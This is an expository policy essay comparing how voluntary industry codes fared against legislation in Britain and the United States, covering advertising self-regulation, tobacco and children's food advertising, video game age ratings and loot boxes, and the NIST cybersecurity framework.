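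## Advertising: self-regulation that lasted, and the products where it did not

Whether a voluntary advertising code becomes law depends on what it covers, as it did with Australia's online codes. In Britain and the United States, bodies created and funded by the advertising industry have judged misleading advertisements for more than fifty years. But the British Parliament banned tobacco advertising in 2002, after three decades of voluntary limits, and a British law has restricted advertising for unhealthy food since January 2026.

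### How the two systems began

British advertising has had a code since 1925, according to *History of self-regulation* by the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). The present system dates from 1961, six years after commercial television began. Advertisers, agencies and media owners formed CAP to write a code for all advertising outside broadcasting. In 1962 they set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to apply it.

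The industry had reason to hurry because a government committee on consumer protection, chaired by Joseph Molony, had been working since 1959 and could have recommended a public regulator. The committee reported in 1962 that voluntary controls could deal with advertising if the industry applied them effectively. Trans Media Watch, a campaign group, credits the industry's action with Britain's decision not to create a statutory regulator. The committee's view supports this explanation, although the Conservative government of the day may not have wanted one anyway.

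In 1974 a new Labour government again threatened to legislate unless the industry improved the system. The industry introduced an automatic levy of 0.1 per cent on display advertising, which paid for more staff and monitoring.

American advertisers moved to regulate themselves in 1971. Critics had accused the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, of doing too little in the early 1960s, and under new leadership it was bringing more cases and seeking harsher penalties. Victor Elting, chairman of the American Advertising Federation, proposed a system modelled closely on the British one (Balasubramanian, 2023, *U.S. Advertising Industry Organizes Self-Regulation*). The National Advertising Division (NAD) would investigate complaints, and the National Advertising Review Board would hear appeals.

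Elting also wanted to copy the British sanctions, which ranged from confidential blacklisting to public naming. He had to give them up because an industry body that punished a firm could break antitrust law. The same concern later restrained the managers of Responsible Care.

### A complaint in Britain

Anyone can complain to the ASA for free, usually within three months of the advertisement's last appearance. Under the ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, a competitor must normally write to the advertiser first and allow five working days for an answer. ASA staff then decide whether the advertisement may have broken the code and whether the likely harm justifies the effort. They close most cases at this point and settle most of the others informally. In an informal settlement, the advertiser promises to change or withdraw the advertisement, and the ASA publishes the advertiser's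 name but no ruling.

In a formal investigation, the advertiser usually has seven working days to reply. The advertiser bears the burden of proof, because the code requires it to hold documentary evidence for any claim that can be tested. ASA staff draft a recommendation, and both sides have five working days to comment. The ASA Council, which has independent and industry members, then decides. The ASA publishes the ruling and leaves it online for five years.

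The ASA aims to finish a case about misleading claims within 115 working days, which is more than five months and longer than many campaigns last. In exceptional cases, it can tell an advertiser to withdraw an advertisement before it finishes the case. An independent reviewer can ask the ASA's Council to reconsider if there is evidence that the decision or the process was wrong.

The ASA can't impose fines, and the law firm CMS reports that some therefore see it as a "soft" regulator. But CMS points out that the ASA can name offenders and is good at getting media owners to block their advertisements. The ASA's *Codes and rulings* page also lists advertisers that keep breaking the rules on their own websites. If none of this works, the ASA can refer a misleading advertiser to Trading Standards, the local authority departments that enforce consumer law. According to the ASA's *Trading Standards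 referrals*, these departments decide for themselves whether to act.

### A complaint in the United States

NAD considers only whether national advertising is true and accurate, not whether it is tasteful or moral. BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs NAD, sets out the procedure in *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025). A competitor pays between $8,000 and $48,000 to file a standard complaint, depending on its revenue and whether it is a BBB National Programs partner.

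The advertiser has 15 business days to answer with evidence. The challenger then has 10 to reply, and the advertiser has 10 to make a final response. NAD then has 15 to meet the two sides and 20 to write its decision. If everyone uses the full time, this takes 70 business days, or 14 weeks. A fast track for single, simple issues takes 20 business days.

An advertiser that loses has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal. An appeal in a standard case costs at least $27,000. Three of the panel's five members come from advertisers, one from an agency and one from outside the industry. Advertisers have a right to appeal, but a challenger must first persuade the board's chair that a different result is substantially likely.

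NAD cannot impose penalties. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, NAD refers the case to a government agency, usually the FTC, and announces the referral. It may also report the advertisement to the platform that carried it.

Users of the American system broadly like it. The American Bar Association's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*, the work of 59 lawyers, company representatives and trade association staff in 2014 and 2015, concluded that the National Advertising Division (NAD) worked well. But it noted that NAD had only a director and six or seven lawyers, and it called for stronger and more transparent funding. The British system, run by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), has a funding problem too. Its levy dates from the age of newspapers and posters, while more than two thirds of the cases the ASA received in 2025 concerned online advertising.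 In the *Annual Report 2025* of the ASA and the Committee of Advertising Practice, ASA chief executive Guy Parker warned that the industry, "including the platforms", could not take its stake in the system for granted.

### How the British code gained legal backing

In 1988 Britain had to implement a European directive on misleading advertising. The government kept the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) as the main regulator outside broadcasting, but if the ASA could not get an advertiser to comply, the Office of Fair Trading could now take the advertiser to court. Trading Standards later took over this role. This legal backing hardened the code, though the industry continued to write and fund it. According to the Committee of Advertising Practice, the ASA has referred few advertisers to either body since.

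In 2004 the industry took over the regulation of television and radio advertising from the state. The Communications Act of 2003 had moved this work from two public bodies to a new regulator, Ofcom, which contracted it out to the ASA. An industry committee took charge of the broadcast advertising codes. The ASA can now have an advertisement taken off the air and refer a broadcaster that ignores it to Ofcom, which has statutory powers to punish the broadcaster.

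Parliament kept the legal duty but handed the daily work to the industry, apparently because the ASA had shown over forty years that it could do it. This reverses the usual story, in which a voluntary code turns into law.

The law behind the ASA has become stronger. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a national regulator, has been able to fine companies for unfair commercial practices without going to court. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, points out that the codes follow consumer law so closely that a breach of one is probably a breach of the other. An advertiser that loses at the ASA therefore risks a fine as well as bad publicity.

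No American law has ever given NAD a similar role, so the American system has stayed voluntary. The FTC serves as a backstop, but it has had power over deceptive advertising since long before 1971 and can use it whether or not NAD refers a case. Under NAD's own procedures, its decisions are not findings that anyone has broken the law.

FTC enforcement is also unpredictable. The agency lists 121 letters about referrals on its website and explains that it sometimes decides against immediate enforcement. In 2020 a company called ConsumerTrack refused to take part in a case about "free" credit scores that allegedly required a subscription. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing Letters*, the FTC took no action, citing its resources and priorities among other factors. The same law firm's *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC* describes a more encouraging outcome, in which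 the advertiser returns to NAD after a call from the FTC.

### What the figures show

Almost all the figures on these systems come from the bodies that run them. The ASA's *2025 Complaints and Cases by Media* gives the results of the 25,397 cases it resolved that year, which arose from about 40,000 complaints:

| Outcome in 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Closed without investigation | 22,220 |
| Investigated informally | 2,794 |
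| Investigated formally and upheld, at least in part | 279 |
| Investigated formally and not upheld | 30 |
| Investigated formally and withdrawn | 74 |

The ASA also reports that advertisers changed or removed 22,383 advertisements in 2025 as a result of its work. Only about 3,000 investigated cases ended with a complaint upheld or some other action against the advertiser, so most of the 22,383 must have come from other work, such as the ASA's own monitoring, which used AI to scan nearly 60 million online advertisements. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025* instead attributes the changes and removals to complaints. The total was nearly 34,000 in 2024, so it may depend heavily on what the ASA chooses to look for.

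Advertisers generally obey the ASA's rulings. ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) records that the ASA had enforced its rulings in 97 per cent of formal investigations. This figure does not measure how much advertising follows the code. When the ASA checked influencers' social media posts in 2025, only 57 per cent of their advertisements were properly labelled, and 34 per cent had no label. This was an improvement on 35 per cent compliance in 2021, though the earlier study covered only Instagram. For paid online alcohol advertising, which is dominated by established companies, compliance was 96 per cent. Self-regulation seems to work best on firms that have a reputation to protect and expect to advertise again.

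NAD is tiny by comparison, closing 143 cases in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Competitors brought 106 of them, NAD opened 34, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. The ASA's complaints come overwhelmingly from the public, whereas NAD mostly gives rival companies a cheaper alternative to a lawsuit. Its cases are well prepared as a result, but a misleading claim that harms no competitor may never reach it.

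NAD has long claimed that more than 90 per cent of advertisers comply with its decisions, and the 2025 results are close to that. It referred 12 of the 143 cases to government and closed another 19 for administrative reasons. Of the cases not closed administratively, 90 per cent ended without a referral. Review board panels upheld NAD in all eight appeals they heard.

Referrals averaged 12 a year from 2013 to 2020 and then five a year up to 2024. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) called this a positive sign and suggested that advertisers who don't know NAD are the most likely to refuse. But the 2025 referrals included T-Mobile, which appears repeatedly in NAD's case list, and in 2026 a major animal health company rejected an appeal ruling, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Ticked Off* (2026) reports. Large companies that know the system well sometimes decide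 to accept a referral.

### Which laws the industry avoided

Neither system kept general law out of advertising. American law already prohibited deceptive advertising when NAD was created in 1971, and within weeks the FTC began demanding that advertisers submit evidence for their claims. In Britain, Parliament made false descriptions of goods a crime in 1968, six years after the ASA began work, and passed more consumer law in 1988, 2008 and 2024. The British code now mostly follows the law, and in 2025 CAP rewrote parts of it to match the 2024 Act.

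The British advertising industry avoided a public regulator. In 1966 a Labour Party commission under Lord Reith, the BBC's first director-general, proposed a statutory consumer body funded by a levy on advertising. No government created one. In 1974 the industry adopted a levy itself, but used the money to fund its own body.

It is harder to find a law that NAD prevented. A 1971 Senate bill would have required advertisers to give their evidence to any consumer who asked, and it failed. But NAD may have had little to do with the bill's failure, because the FTC's new demands met part of the same concern.

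Advertising to children offers a better case that self-regulation delayed binding rules. BBB National Programs' *50 Years of Advertising Industry Self-Regulation* reports that the FTC had set up a group to draft a code on the subject, and that the industry responded in June 1974 by creating a children's unit alongside NAD. Any delay lasted only until 1978, when the FTC proposed banning television advertising to the youngest children. Congress blocked the ban in 1980 by restricting the FTC's powers, after heavy lobbying by the affected industries.

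Self-regulation did change how firms experienced the existing law. Balasubramanian notes that the review board was gentler than the FTC in similar cases, requiring advertisers to change or drop a claim where the FTC might have made them run corrections. This leniency helped companies that would otherwise have faced the FTC, but most would not have, because the government seldom acts in purely competitive disputes, according to ANA (2019), the national advertisers' association. In those disputes, NAD adds enforcement that would not otherwise exist.

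The industry's rules can also serve advertisers at the expense of the public. In the 1970s advertisers worried about rivals disparaging them by name. *The US advertising industry's self-regulation of comparative advertising* (Beard, 2012) describes an "extraordinary conflict" between the industry, its self-regulators and the FTC. The FTC favoured truthful comparisons because they help people choose, and in 1979 it warned that industry codes should not discourage them.

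### Tobacco

The British government banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, using its existing powers over broadcasting. For everything else, it relied on voluntary agreements with the tobacco companies from 1971. The first agreements introduced health warnings, and later ones kept posters away from schools and cut spending on posters. The Advertising Standards Authority also applied a special cigarette code that barred advertisements from linking smoking with glamour or success. Agencies responded with surreal images, such as the slashed purple silk that complied with the code and made Silk Cut famous.

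The evidence against smoking was strong well before these agreements. The Royal College of Physicians published its report on smoking and lung cancer in 1962, the year the ASA opened. It took longer to show that advertising made people smoke more, and the companies insisted that advertising only moved smokers between brands. In 1992 the health department's chief economist, Clive Smee, reviewed countries that had banned tobacco advertising and concluded that the bans had reduced smoking. The Conservative government still preferred to tighten the voluntary agreement.

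Labour promised a ban in 1997, and Parliament passed the Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act in 2002, forty years after the doctors' report. The law replaced the voluntary limits, and most print and poster advertising ended in February 2003. The voluntary agreements probably contributed to the delay, since ministers could cite them whenever the question of a ban came up. A change of government seems to have mattered more than any new failure of the code.

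Advertisers had little reason to make the tobacco limits work. James Best, CAP's chair, writes in the 2025 annual report that the industry supports its codes because people respond to advertising they trust. A rule against false claims protects honest companies from dishonest ones, and companies will pay NAD thousands of dollars to have it enforced against a rival. But a cigarette advertisement does harm even if every word is true, because it sells cigarettes. Only a limit that reduces sales is effective, and no industry has an interest in enforcing such a limit against itself.

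American cigarette makers also adopted an advertising code, in 1964, and Congress banned their broadcast advertising from January 1971. Free-speech law made later limits harder to impose. In 1976 the Supreme Court gave advertising constitutional protection, and since 1980 governments restricting truthful advertising for a legal product have had to show that the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. In 2001 the court struck down Massachusetts' limits on tobacco advertising near schools, partly on these grounds. The companies had already given up billboards and cartoon characters in a 1998 settlement of lawsuits by 46 states, but the settlement was a contract rather than a law.

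### Food advertising to children

Britain limited unhealthy food advertising in stages. From 2007 Ofcom kept it out of children's television, and in 2017 the Committee of Advertising Practice extended similar limits to other children's media, including online. Campaigners objected that children also watch family programmes in the evening and see much of the same online content as adults. Parliament legislated in 2022, but the restrictions took effect in January 2026, three years later than ministers first planned.

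The law bans paid online advertising for identifiable "less healthy" products, and television advertising for them between 5.30 am and 9 pm. It exempts businesses with fewer than 250 employees. It also lets large companies advertise a brand without showing a particular product, so a burger chain can still promote its name. In early 2025 lawyers advised CAP that the Act did not clearly contain the brand exemption. Ministers then delayed the start of the restrictions and changed the law to make the exemption explicit.

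The ASA applies these restrictions under Ofcom's authority, and CAP wrote the guidance on them. Parliament decided the industry's own limits were too weak but still trusted the industry's regulator to enforce stricter ones.

The evidence against food advertising was much weaker than the evidence against tobacco. The government estimated that the law would remove 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets, which is less than two calories a day for each of the country's roughly 12 million children. The benefit would be uneven, and the government expected the law to prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity. But food advertising was clearly not as dangerous as cigarettes, which may be why the law had so many exemptions and delays.

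The United States still relies on an industry pledge to limit what food companies advertise to children under 12. Large companies started it in 2006 with the FTC's encouragement, and BBB National Programs oversees it. Each company at first chose its own nutrition standards. In April 2011 four federal agencies proposed tougher standards, covering children up to 17. These were also voluntary, but companies fought them hard, arguing among other things that guidelines from their own regulators would be voluntary in name only. That July the industry announced common standards for its pledge, which were easier to meet than the agencies' proposal. In December Congress told the agencies to weigh the costs and benefits before finalizing their standards, and the agencies dropped the proposal.

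The industry's code thus helped prevent a rival government code, which would also have been voluntary. American and British officials had much the same research on food advertising, so the evidence can't explain why they adopted different policies. Free-speech law is part of the reason, because a ban like Britain's would face a serious challenge in an American court. But no court ever had to decide, because Congress stopped the FTC in 1980 and the four agencies in 2011, both times after the industry lobbied it to.

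## Video game ratings: one problem, two outcomes

American courts never had to rule on limits to food advertising for children, but the Supreme Court struck down a state law that would have limited violent video games. American and British shops sell many of the same games, and in both countries the industry set up its own age ratings. Britain gave those ratings the force of law, while in the United States they are still voluntary.

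### A bill that the industry could make unnecessary

On 9 December 1993, Senator Joseph Lieberman showed a Senate hearing clips from two games. In *Mortal Kombat*, players could finish off an opponent by ripping out his heart. In *Night Trap*, hooded men attacked young women with a tool for draining blood. Game makers and retailers had announced earlier that day that they would develop ratings, but at the hearing Nintendo and Sega attacked each other's products (Walsh, 1993, *Coalition To Develop Rating System for Video Games*). Senator Herb Kohl told the industry, "If you don't do something about it, we will."

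In February 1994 Lieberman, Kohl and a third senator introduced the Video Game Rating Act of 1994 in the Senate. It would have created a five-member federal commission, which for its first year could only help the industry develop a voluntary system. After that, the commission could require makers and sellers to tell buyers about violence and sex in games, but could not ban sales to children. It would close within 90 days of finding the industry's own standards adequate, or otherwise at the end of 1996. The bill would also have let competitors agree on guidelines without the risk of breaking antitrust law, a risk that had worried the chemical and advertising associations, but it did not protect boycotts.

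The industry acted before Congress did. Twelve makers of console games, including Sega and Nintendo, formed a trade association, which created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Publishers would send the board videos and scripts showing their games' most extreme content. Three trained reviewers would then recommend one of five age categories, from "early childhood" to "adults only". A review cost $500, and a publisher that hid material could be fined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994).

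At a hearing on 29 July, Lieberman said the senators would drop their bill once the ratings were in use (Supermarket News, *Rating system gets 2 senators' votes*). The board issued its first ratings on 16 September (GameSpot, *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group*, 2014), and Congress never passed the bill.

Makers of personal computer games had a rival scheme, because they did not want to answer to a body controlled by companies with competing platforms. The ESRB had a strong advantage because Toys R Us and Wal-Mart, the two largest game retailers, promised to sell only rated games. A publisher that left its games unrated would lose its biggest customers, a much harsher penalty than any Responsible Care's managers had used.

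This is an unusually well documented case of a code preventing a law, since the bill's sponsors said publicly what would make them withdraw it. But the bill might have failed anyway. The House version had only 19 cosponsors, and its last major action was in May 1994, according to ProPublica's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*. The sponsors also gave up little, because the bill's main purpose was to get games labelled.

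### Sending teenagers to the shops

The labels told parents what was in a game, but they did not stop a child from buying it. In 1994 a Wal-Mart official told the Los Angeles Times that asking every buyer for proof of age would probably be "cumbersome". After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, the FTC began to test shops by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy games rated M, meaning suitable for ages 17 and over.

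| FTC survey | Under-age shoppers able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005–06 | 42% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010–11 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

A change in the shops sampled accounts for some of this fall. The FTC found that about a quarter of the 406 shops in the 2005–06 round were local or regional sellers, where 63 per cent of attempts succeeded, against 35 per cent at national sellers. The last two rounds covered only national and regional chains. A fairer comparison, of 35 per cent at national sellers in 2005–06 with 13 per cent in 2012, still shows a large improvement.

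Shops enforced the game ratings better than other voluntary ratings. In the 2012 round, teenagers sent by the FTC bought tickets to R-rated films in 24 per cent of attempts, R-rated DVDs in 30 per cent and music CDs with a warning label in 47 per cent. Target refused all 37 attempts to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs about half the time, which suggests its staff could check ages when the company made it a priority.

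Retailers had particular reasons to be careful with games. Most large ones belonged to an ESRB council that sent its own mystery shoppers to members' stores twice a year, according to the FTC's 2009 report to Congress. They also faced new legislation. Lieberman had been satisfied with the code in 1994. But in late 2005 he joined Senators Hillary Clinton and Evan Bayh in proposing fines for store managers who sold M-rated games to anyone under 17 (GameSpot's *Game-restriction bill submitted to congress*). Several states passed their own laws at about this time.

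The FTC's figures fell fastest during these years, as one would expect if firms do more when they feel threatened. The surveys probably also put pressure on shops, especially because the FTC published results for each large chain.

### Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association

California's 2005 law banned the sale or rental of "violent video games" to anyone under 18 and required an "18" label on the box. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1,000. The law applied to games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human image, if the game as a whole appealed to minors' morbid interests, offended community standards and had no serious value for minors. The industry sued before the state could enforce it.

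The US Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, treated games as speech, like books and films. American law leaves a few kinds of speech unprotected, such as obscenity, but has never included violence among them, even for children. As an example of violence in children's stories, Scalia cited Hansel and Gretel, who kill their captor by baking her in an oven.

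California therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a restriction is necessary to serve a compelling interest. Its evidence was too weak. The studies it relied on found correlations but did not prove that games cause aggression, and one of its main researchers had admitted that cartoons, which California did not restrict, have similar effects. The law also let a parent, aunt or uncle give a child any game, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that the games were dangerous.

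The state also argued that the law would help parents control what their children played, but the voluntary ratings weakened this argument. Scalia cited the FTC's finding that the game industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping adult products from children. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer replied that 20 per cent of under-age shoppers could still buy M-rated games. Scalia answered that some gap is unavoidable, since a study had found that about 18 per cent of retailers sold alcohol to minors even though doing so is illegal. He concluded that closing the "remaining modest gap" could not be a compelling interest.

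A good code can therefore help defeat a law in court by making the law look unnecessary. In *Brown*, though, the code was probably not decisive. The law had other serious faults, and federal appeals courts had already ruled against similar restrictions in 2001 and 2003, when the FTC's shoppers could still buy M-rated games in 78 and 69 per cent of attempts respectively. Two of the justices who voted against California, Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts, objected mainly to the law's imprecise wording and did not rule out legislation.

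### How Britain made the industry's ratings law

Britain's Video Recordings Act 1984 required the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) to rate videos, but covered games only if they contained material such as gross violence or sexual activity. From 2003 most other games carried ratings from Pan European Game Information (PEGI), the European industry's own system. Publishers answered a questionnaire about each game, and an administrator then played it to check the answers. In 2007 PEGI rated 1,130 games and the BBFC 262. A shop could legally sell a ten-year-old a game that had only a PEGI 16 rating.

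The prime minister asked the psychologist Tanya Byron to review the risks that games and the internet posed to children. In her March 2008 report, she found the double system confusing and recommended making all ratings of 12 and above legally binding. She suggested that the BBFC rate those games and PEGI rate the rest. The government consulted on this "hybrid" and three alternatives, and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to a Consultation* (2009) estimated what each would cost publishers.

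| Option | Legal force for all games rated 12 and over | Yearly cost to publishers |
|---|---|---|
| BBFC and PEGI share the work | Yes | £5.7 million |
| BBFC rates everything | Yes | £7.2 million |
| PEGI rates everything | Yes | £5.4 million |
| Voluntary code for retailers and suppliers | No | £3.5 million |

The industry overwhelmingly supported making PEGI's ratings law, although a voluntary code would have saved it about £1.9 million a year. Almost no one else supported a voluntary code, and the government had at first preferred the hybrid, so the publishers' realistic alternative was a larger role for the BBFC. Publishers found the BBFC's guidelines harder to predict than PEGI's, and cutting a scene from a finished game is much more expensive than cutting one from a film. The government chose PEGI in June 2009 and admitted that it was "a close call". The publishers, like the American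 chemical companies that asked for a security law, wanted to influence which law they got.

Parliament then extended compulsory rating to games suitable only for people aged 12 and over. According to its official notes, the *Digital Economy Act 2010* based the test for these games on PEGI's criteria, including violence, illegal drugs and swearing. Ministers can change the criteria with Parliament's approval. The Video Standards Council, which already helped to run PEGI in Britain, became the legal authority for rating games and could effectively ban a game by refusing to rate it. Lawmakers had hardened the code in both of the usual ways, by copying its content and giving legal backing to the existing system.

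### Enforcement in British shops

The rules took effect at the end of July 2012. A shop assistant who sells a game to a child younger than its PEGI rating of 12, 16 or 18 commits a crime. According to Out-Law News' *New video games age-rating regime comes into force*, the maximum penalty was initially six months in prison and a £5,000 fine, or two years in prison and an unlimited fine for supplying games without displaying the rating. Trading Standards enforces the law.

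It is hard to say how well this works, because Britain seems to have no equivalent of the FTC's surveys. The available tests are small and predate the new rules. Kotaku's *UK undercover operation reveals illegal game selling* reports that Trading Standards in Dundee sent a 14-year-old to buy 18-rated games, which the 1984 Act already covered, and 12 of 16 shops sold them. In Harrow, a magazine's 15-year-old shopper bought games at three chains, and Trading Standards decided to monitor the shops rather than prosecute, according to Out-Law News. One city's 16 shops can't represent the country, but the Dundee result was far worse than the 20 per cent the FTC found in 2009, even though the sales were a criminal offence in Britain and American chains faced no penalty.

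The shops in those tests could not properly have been convicted anyway. While preparing the 2010 Act, officials discovered that Britain had never notified the 1984 Act to the European Commission, as EU rules required. This made the 1984 Act unenforceable against individuals, although everyone had treated its rating system as binding for 25 years. Parliament re-enacted it in January 2010 (Prosser (2010), in *Parliament Re-enacts Video Recordings Legislation*).

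The new law had a larger gap, because it makes under-age supply a crime only for physical copies, not for downloads or streaming, according to Mondaq's *PEGI ratings for online games*. The Video Standards Council had told the 2009 consultation that most games would be available only online within about five years. Parliament gave the ratings legal force in shops just as customers were moving online. The FTC's results have the same limitation, since its teenagers never tried to download a game.

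### What the comparison can explain

The games can't explain why the US and Britain ended up with different rules. Free-speech law is the obvious alternative explanation, and the state laws are the best evidence for it. California, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Louisiana all passed restrictions even though the ESRB was already rating games, so the voluntary code plainly had not satisfied all American legislators. Courts blocked those laws. In *Brown*, 11 states supported California, while nine states and Puerto Rico supported the industry. In Britain, free expression is a qualified right that the government can balance against the protection of health and morals. The 2009 impact assessment dealt with the issue in one paragraph.

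Besides the difference in free-speech law, Britain already had a statute, a list of offences and a body that could ban games, so ministers only had to widen the range of games covered. Congress would have had to create a system from nothing. British publishers also had a reason to want a law, because a rival regulator could take over their ratings. American publishers had no such rival and no reason to give up a voluntary system that courts were protecting.

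Free-speech law also can't fully explain why the 1994 and 2005 bills failed in Congress, because neither became law and the courts had nothing to strike down. The 1994 bill would only have required information about games, which might have been easier to defend than a ban on sales. The code, along with the ordinary difficulty of passing any bill, is a better explanation for the failures in Congress.

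### Loot boxes and online play

Age ratings were designed to cover what a game shows, but many recent worries are about how it makes money. Loot boxes, for example, resemble gambling because players pay for a random selection of virtual items. The British government decided in July 2022 not to extend the Gambling Act to them, despite evidence of an "association" with harm. An industry group convened by the government published voluntary principles a year later, according to Lewis Silkin's *New UK principles and guidance on loot boxes published* (2023).

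PEGI has since become much stricter. Since June 2026 it has given a rating of at least 16 to new games with paid random items, and 18 to games with online chat that players can't block or report. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) reports that in October PEGI began raising the ratings of older download-only games, including *Pokémon Go*. PEGI said it was following the German ratings body, which had changed its criteria in 2023 after Germany updated its youth protection law. A law in one country led to a stricter industry code across much of Europe.

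In Britain, the new ratings can also change what the law forbids, without a vote in Parliament. A shop that sells a 15-year-old a boxed game newly rated 16 may now be committing a crime. It is less clear whether this applies to sports games, because the 2010 Act exempts them unless they contain material such as gross violence. For a download like *Pokémon Go*, the higher rating is only advice to parents, and Apple's iOS store and Steam, the main shop for PC games, don't use PEGI, according to PEGI (2026).

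The stricter ratings have not ended the demand for laws. Norway's gambling regulator has proposed three ways to bring loot boxes under gambling law, and the European Commission has been consulting on an EU Kids Act, according to the trade site GamesMarket (Steininger, *Paid Random Items*, 2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks PEGI's approach may ease policymakers' concerns, many of which are about children. That may be optimistic, since an age rating doesn't protect adults from overspending.

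In the United States, New York's attorney general has sued Valve, the company behind Steam, for promoting illegal gambling through loot boxes (Esports Legal News (2026)), and Valve faces a similar suit in Washington state. *Brown* may protect Valve less in these cases, because gambling law regulates paying for a chance to win something, whatever the game depicts. The Supreme Court also upheld age checks for online pornography in 2025, under a less demanding test than it used in *Brown*. But *Brown* had already distinguished sexual material from violence, so the newer ruling does not clearly permit laws like California's.

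## Two US government blueprints: cybersecurity and consumer privacy

In 2012 and 2013 the Obama administration launched two voluntary schemes on subjects where Congress had passed no general law. The government started these schemes itself, unlike the American game ratings, which publishers introduced because they feared a law. The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of February 2012 set out how companies should treat personal data. A year later the president ordered a framework for protecting power grids, banks and other essential systems from cyberattack.

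By 2017 federal agencies had to use the cybersecurity framework, while the privacy scheme had stalled without becoming a bill in Congress. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) attributes the difference to the tools available to the White House, which could spread the security framework through budgets and purchasing but needed Congress to make companies respect privacy.

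### From a voluntary framework to an order

Congress considered bills to protect critical infrastructure in 2011 and 2012 but enacted none of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014). President Obama then issued *Executive Order 13636* (2013), which gave NIST a year to produce a framework based as far as possible on standards that industry already used.

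The order gave regulators no new powers, but it directed those already responsible for infrastructure security to say whether they could base requirements on the framework, and to propose action if existing rules were too weak. Compulsory rules for private companies were therefore possible from the start, at least in industries that had a regulator.

NIST published the framework in February 2014. It divides security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An electricity company, for example, would list its computers and the risks to them, limit who can log in, watch for intruders, plan its response to an attack and prepare to restore its systems. The company decides how far to go with each. Later that year Congress passed a law that confirmed NIST's role but kept the framework voluntary.

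The framework first reached federal agencies through their audits. By law, each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, evaluates its information security every year. The Department of Homeland Security's *FY 2016 Inspector General Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Reporting* (2016) organized the inspectors' questions around the framework's five functions. Each function was worth up to 20 points, and an agency had to reach the fourth of five levels to count as effective. Inspectors were using the framework to grade agencies before any president had ordered agencies to use it. Liu thinks this made the later change easier, because agencies already had the staff and the audits.

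In May 2017, President Trump's *Executive Order 13800* required every agency head to use the framework, "or any successor document", and to report within 90 days. The order therefore covers new versions automatically, whereas a new version of the toy safety standard becomes binding only once the CPSC accepts it. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said agencies would now "practice what we preach", according to the news site MeriTalk.

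Liu argues that agencies complied because OMB could flag or cut the technology budgets of those that did badly. The official texts describe a less punitive link between security and budgets. OMB told agencies to organise their technology budget requests by the framework's functions, and the order asked OMB to plan for "unmet budgetary needs", so an agency with poor security might have hoped for more money. Still, few agencies would want to ignore the office that reviews their budgets.

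Using the framework did not quickly make agencies secure. OMB's *Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination Report and Action Plan* (2018) rated the programmes of 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk". Agencies had had only a year to fix old computer systems, though, and the review did rate them all on the same scale.

### What suppliers and other companies must do

Liu writes that purchasing rules extended the framework to government contractors. But the contractors' main duties are based on a separate NIST document, Special Publication 800-171, which lists security requirements for sensitive but unclassified information. A rule proposed in June 2026 would add these duties to federal contracts generally and require contractors to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026).

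The Pentagon also planned to have outside assessors check many of its contractors, but suspended that requirement in July 2026, four months before it was due to take effect. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that defence contractors must still protect the information and report incidents.

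States have brought the framework into private lawsuits. Ohio's 2018 safe harbour law grew out of a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) recounts that regulators investigated for five years, and that settlement negotiators kept returning to the question of what counts as reasonable security but never resolved it. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, gathered outside experts, who proposed giving companies an economic reason to improve instead of trying to scare them.

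An Ohio company sued for negligence after hackers steal customer records has a defence if it kept to a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists NIST's framework and several alternatives, and gives companies a year to conform to the changes when NIST revises its framework. The defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract or action by the attorney general. The law firm Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warned that a company may struggle to prove that it conforms to NIST's framework, because the framework has no standard certification.

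Other states later passed their own legal protections, which Crowell's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) compares. Utah and Iowa offer a defence like Ohio's. Connecticut protects companies that follow a recognised framework only from punitive damages, and Texas does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee and Nebraska shield companies from class actions unless they were grossly negligent. Neither state requires companies to follow a framework for this protection, so these laws give them little reason to adopt one.

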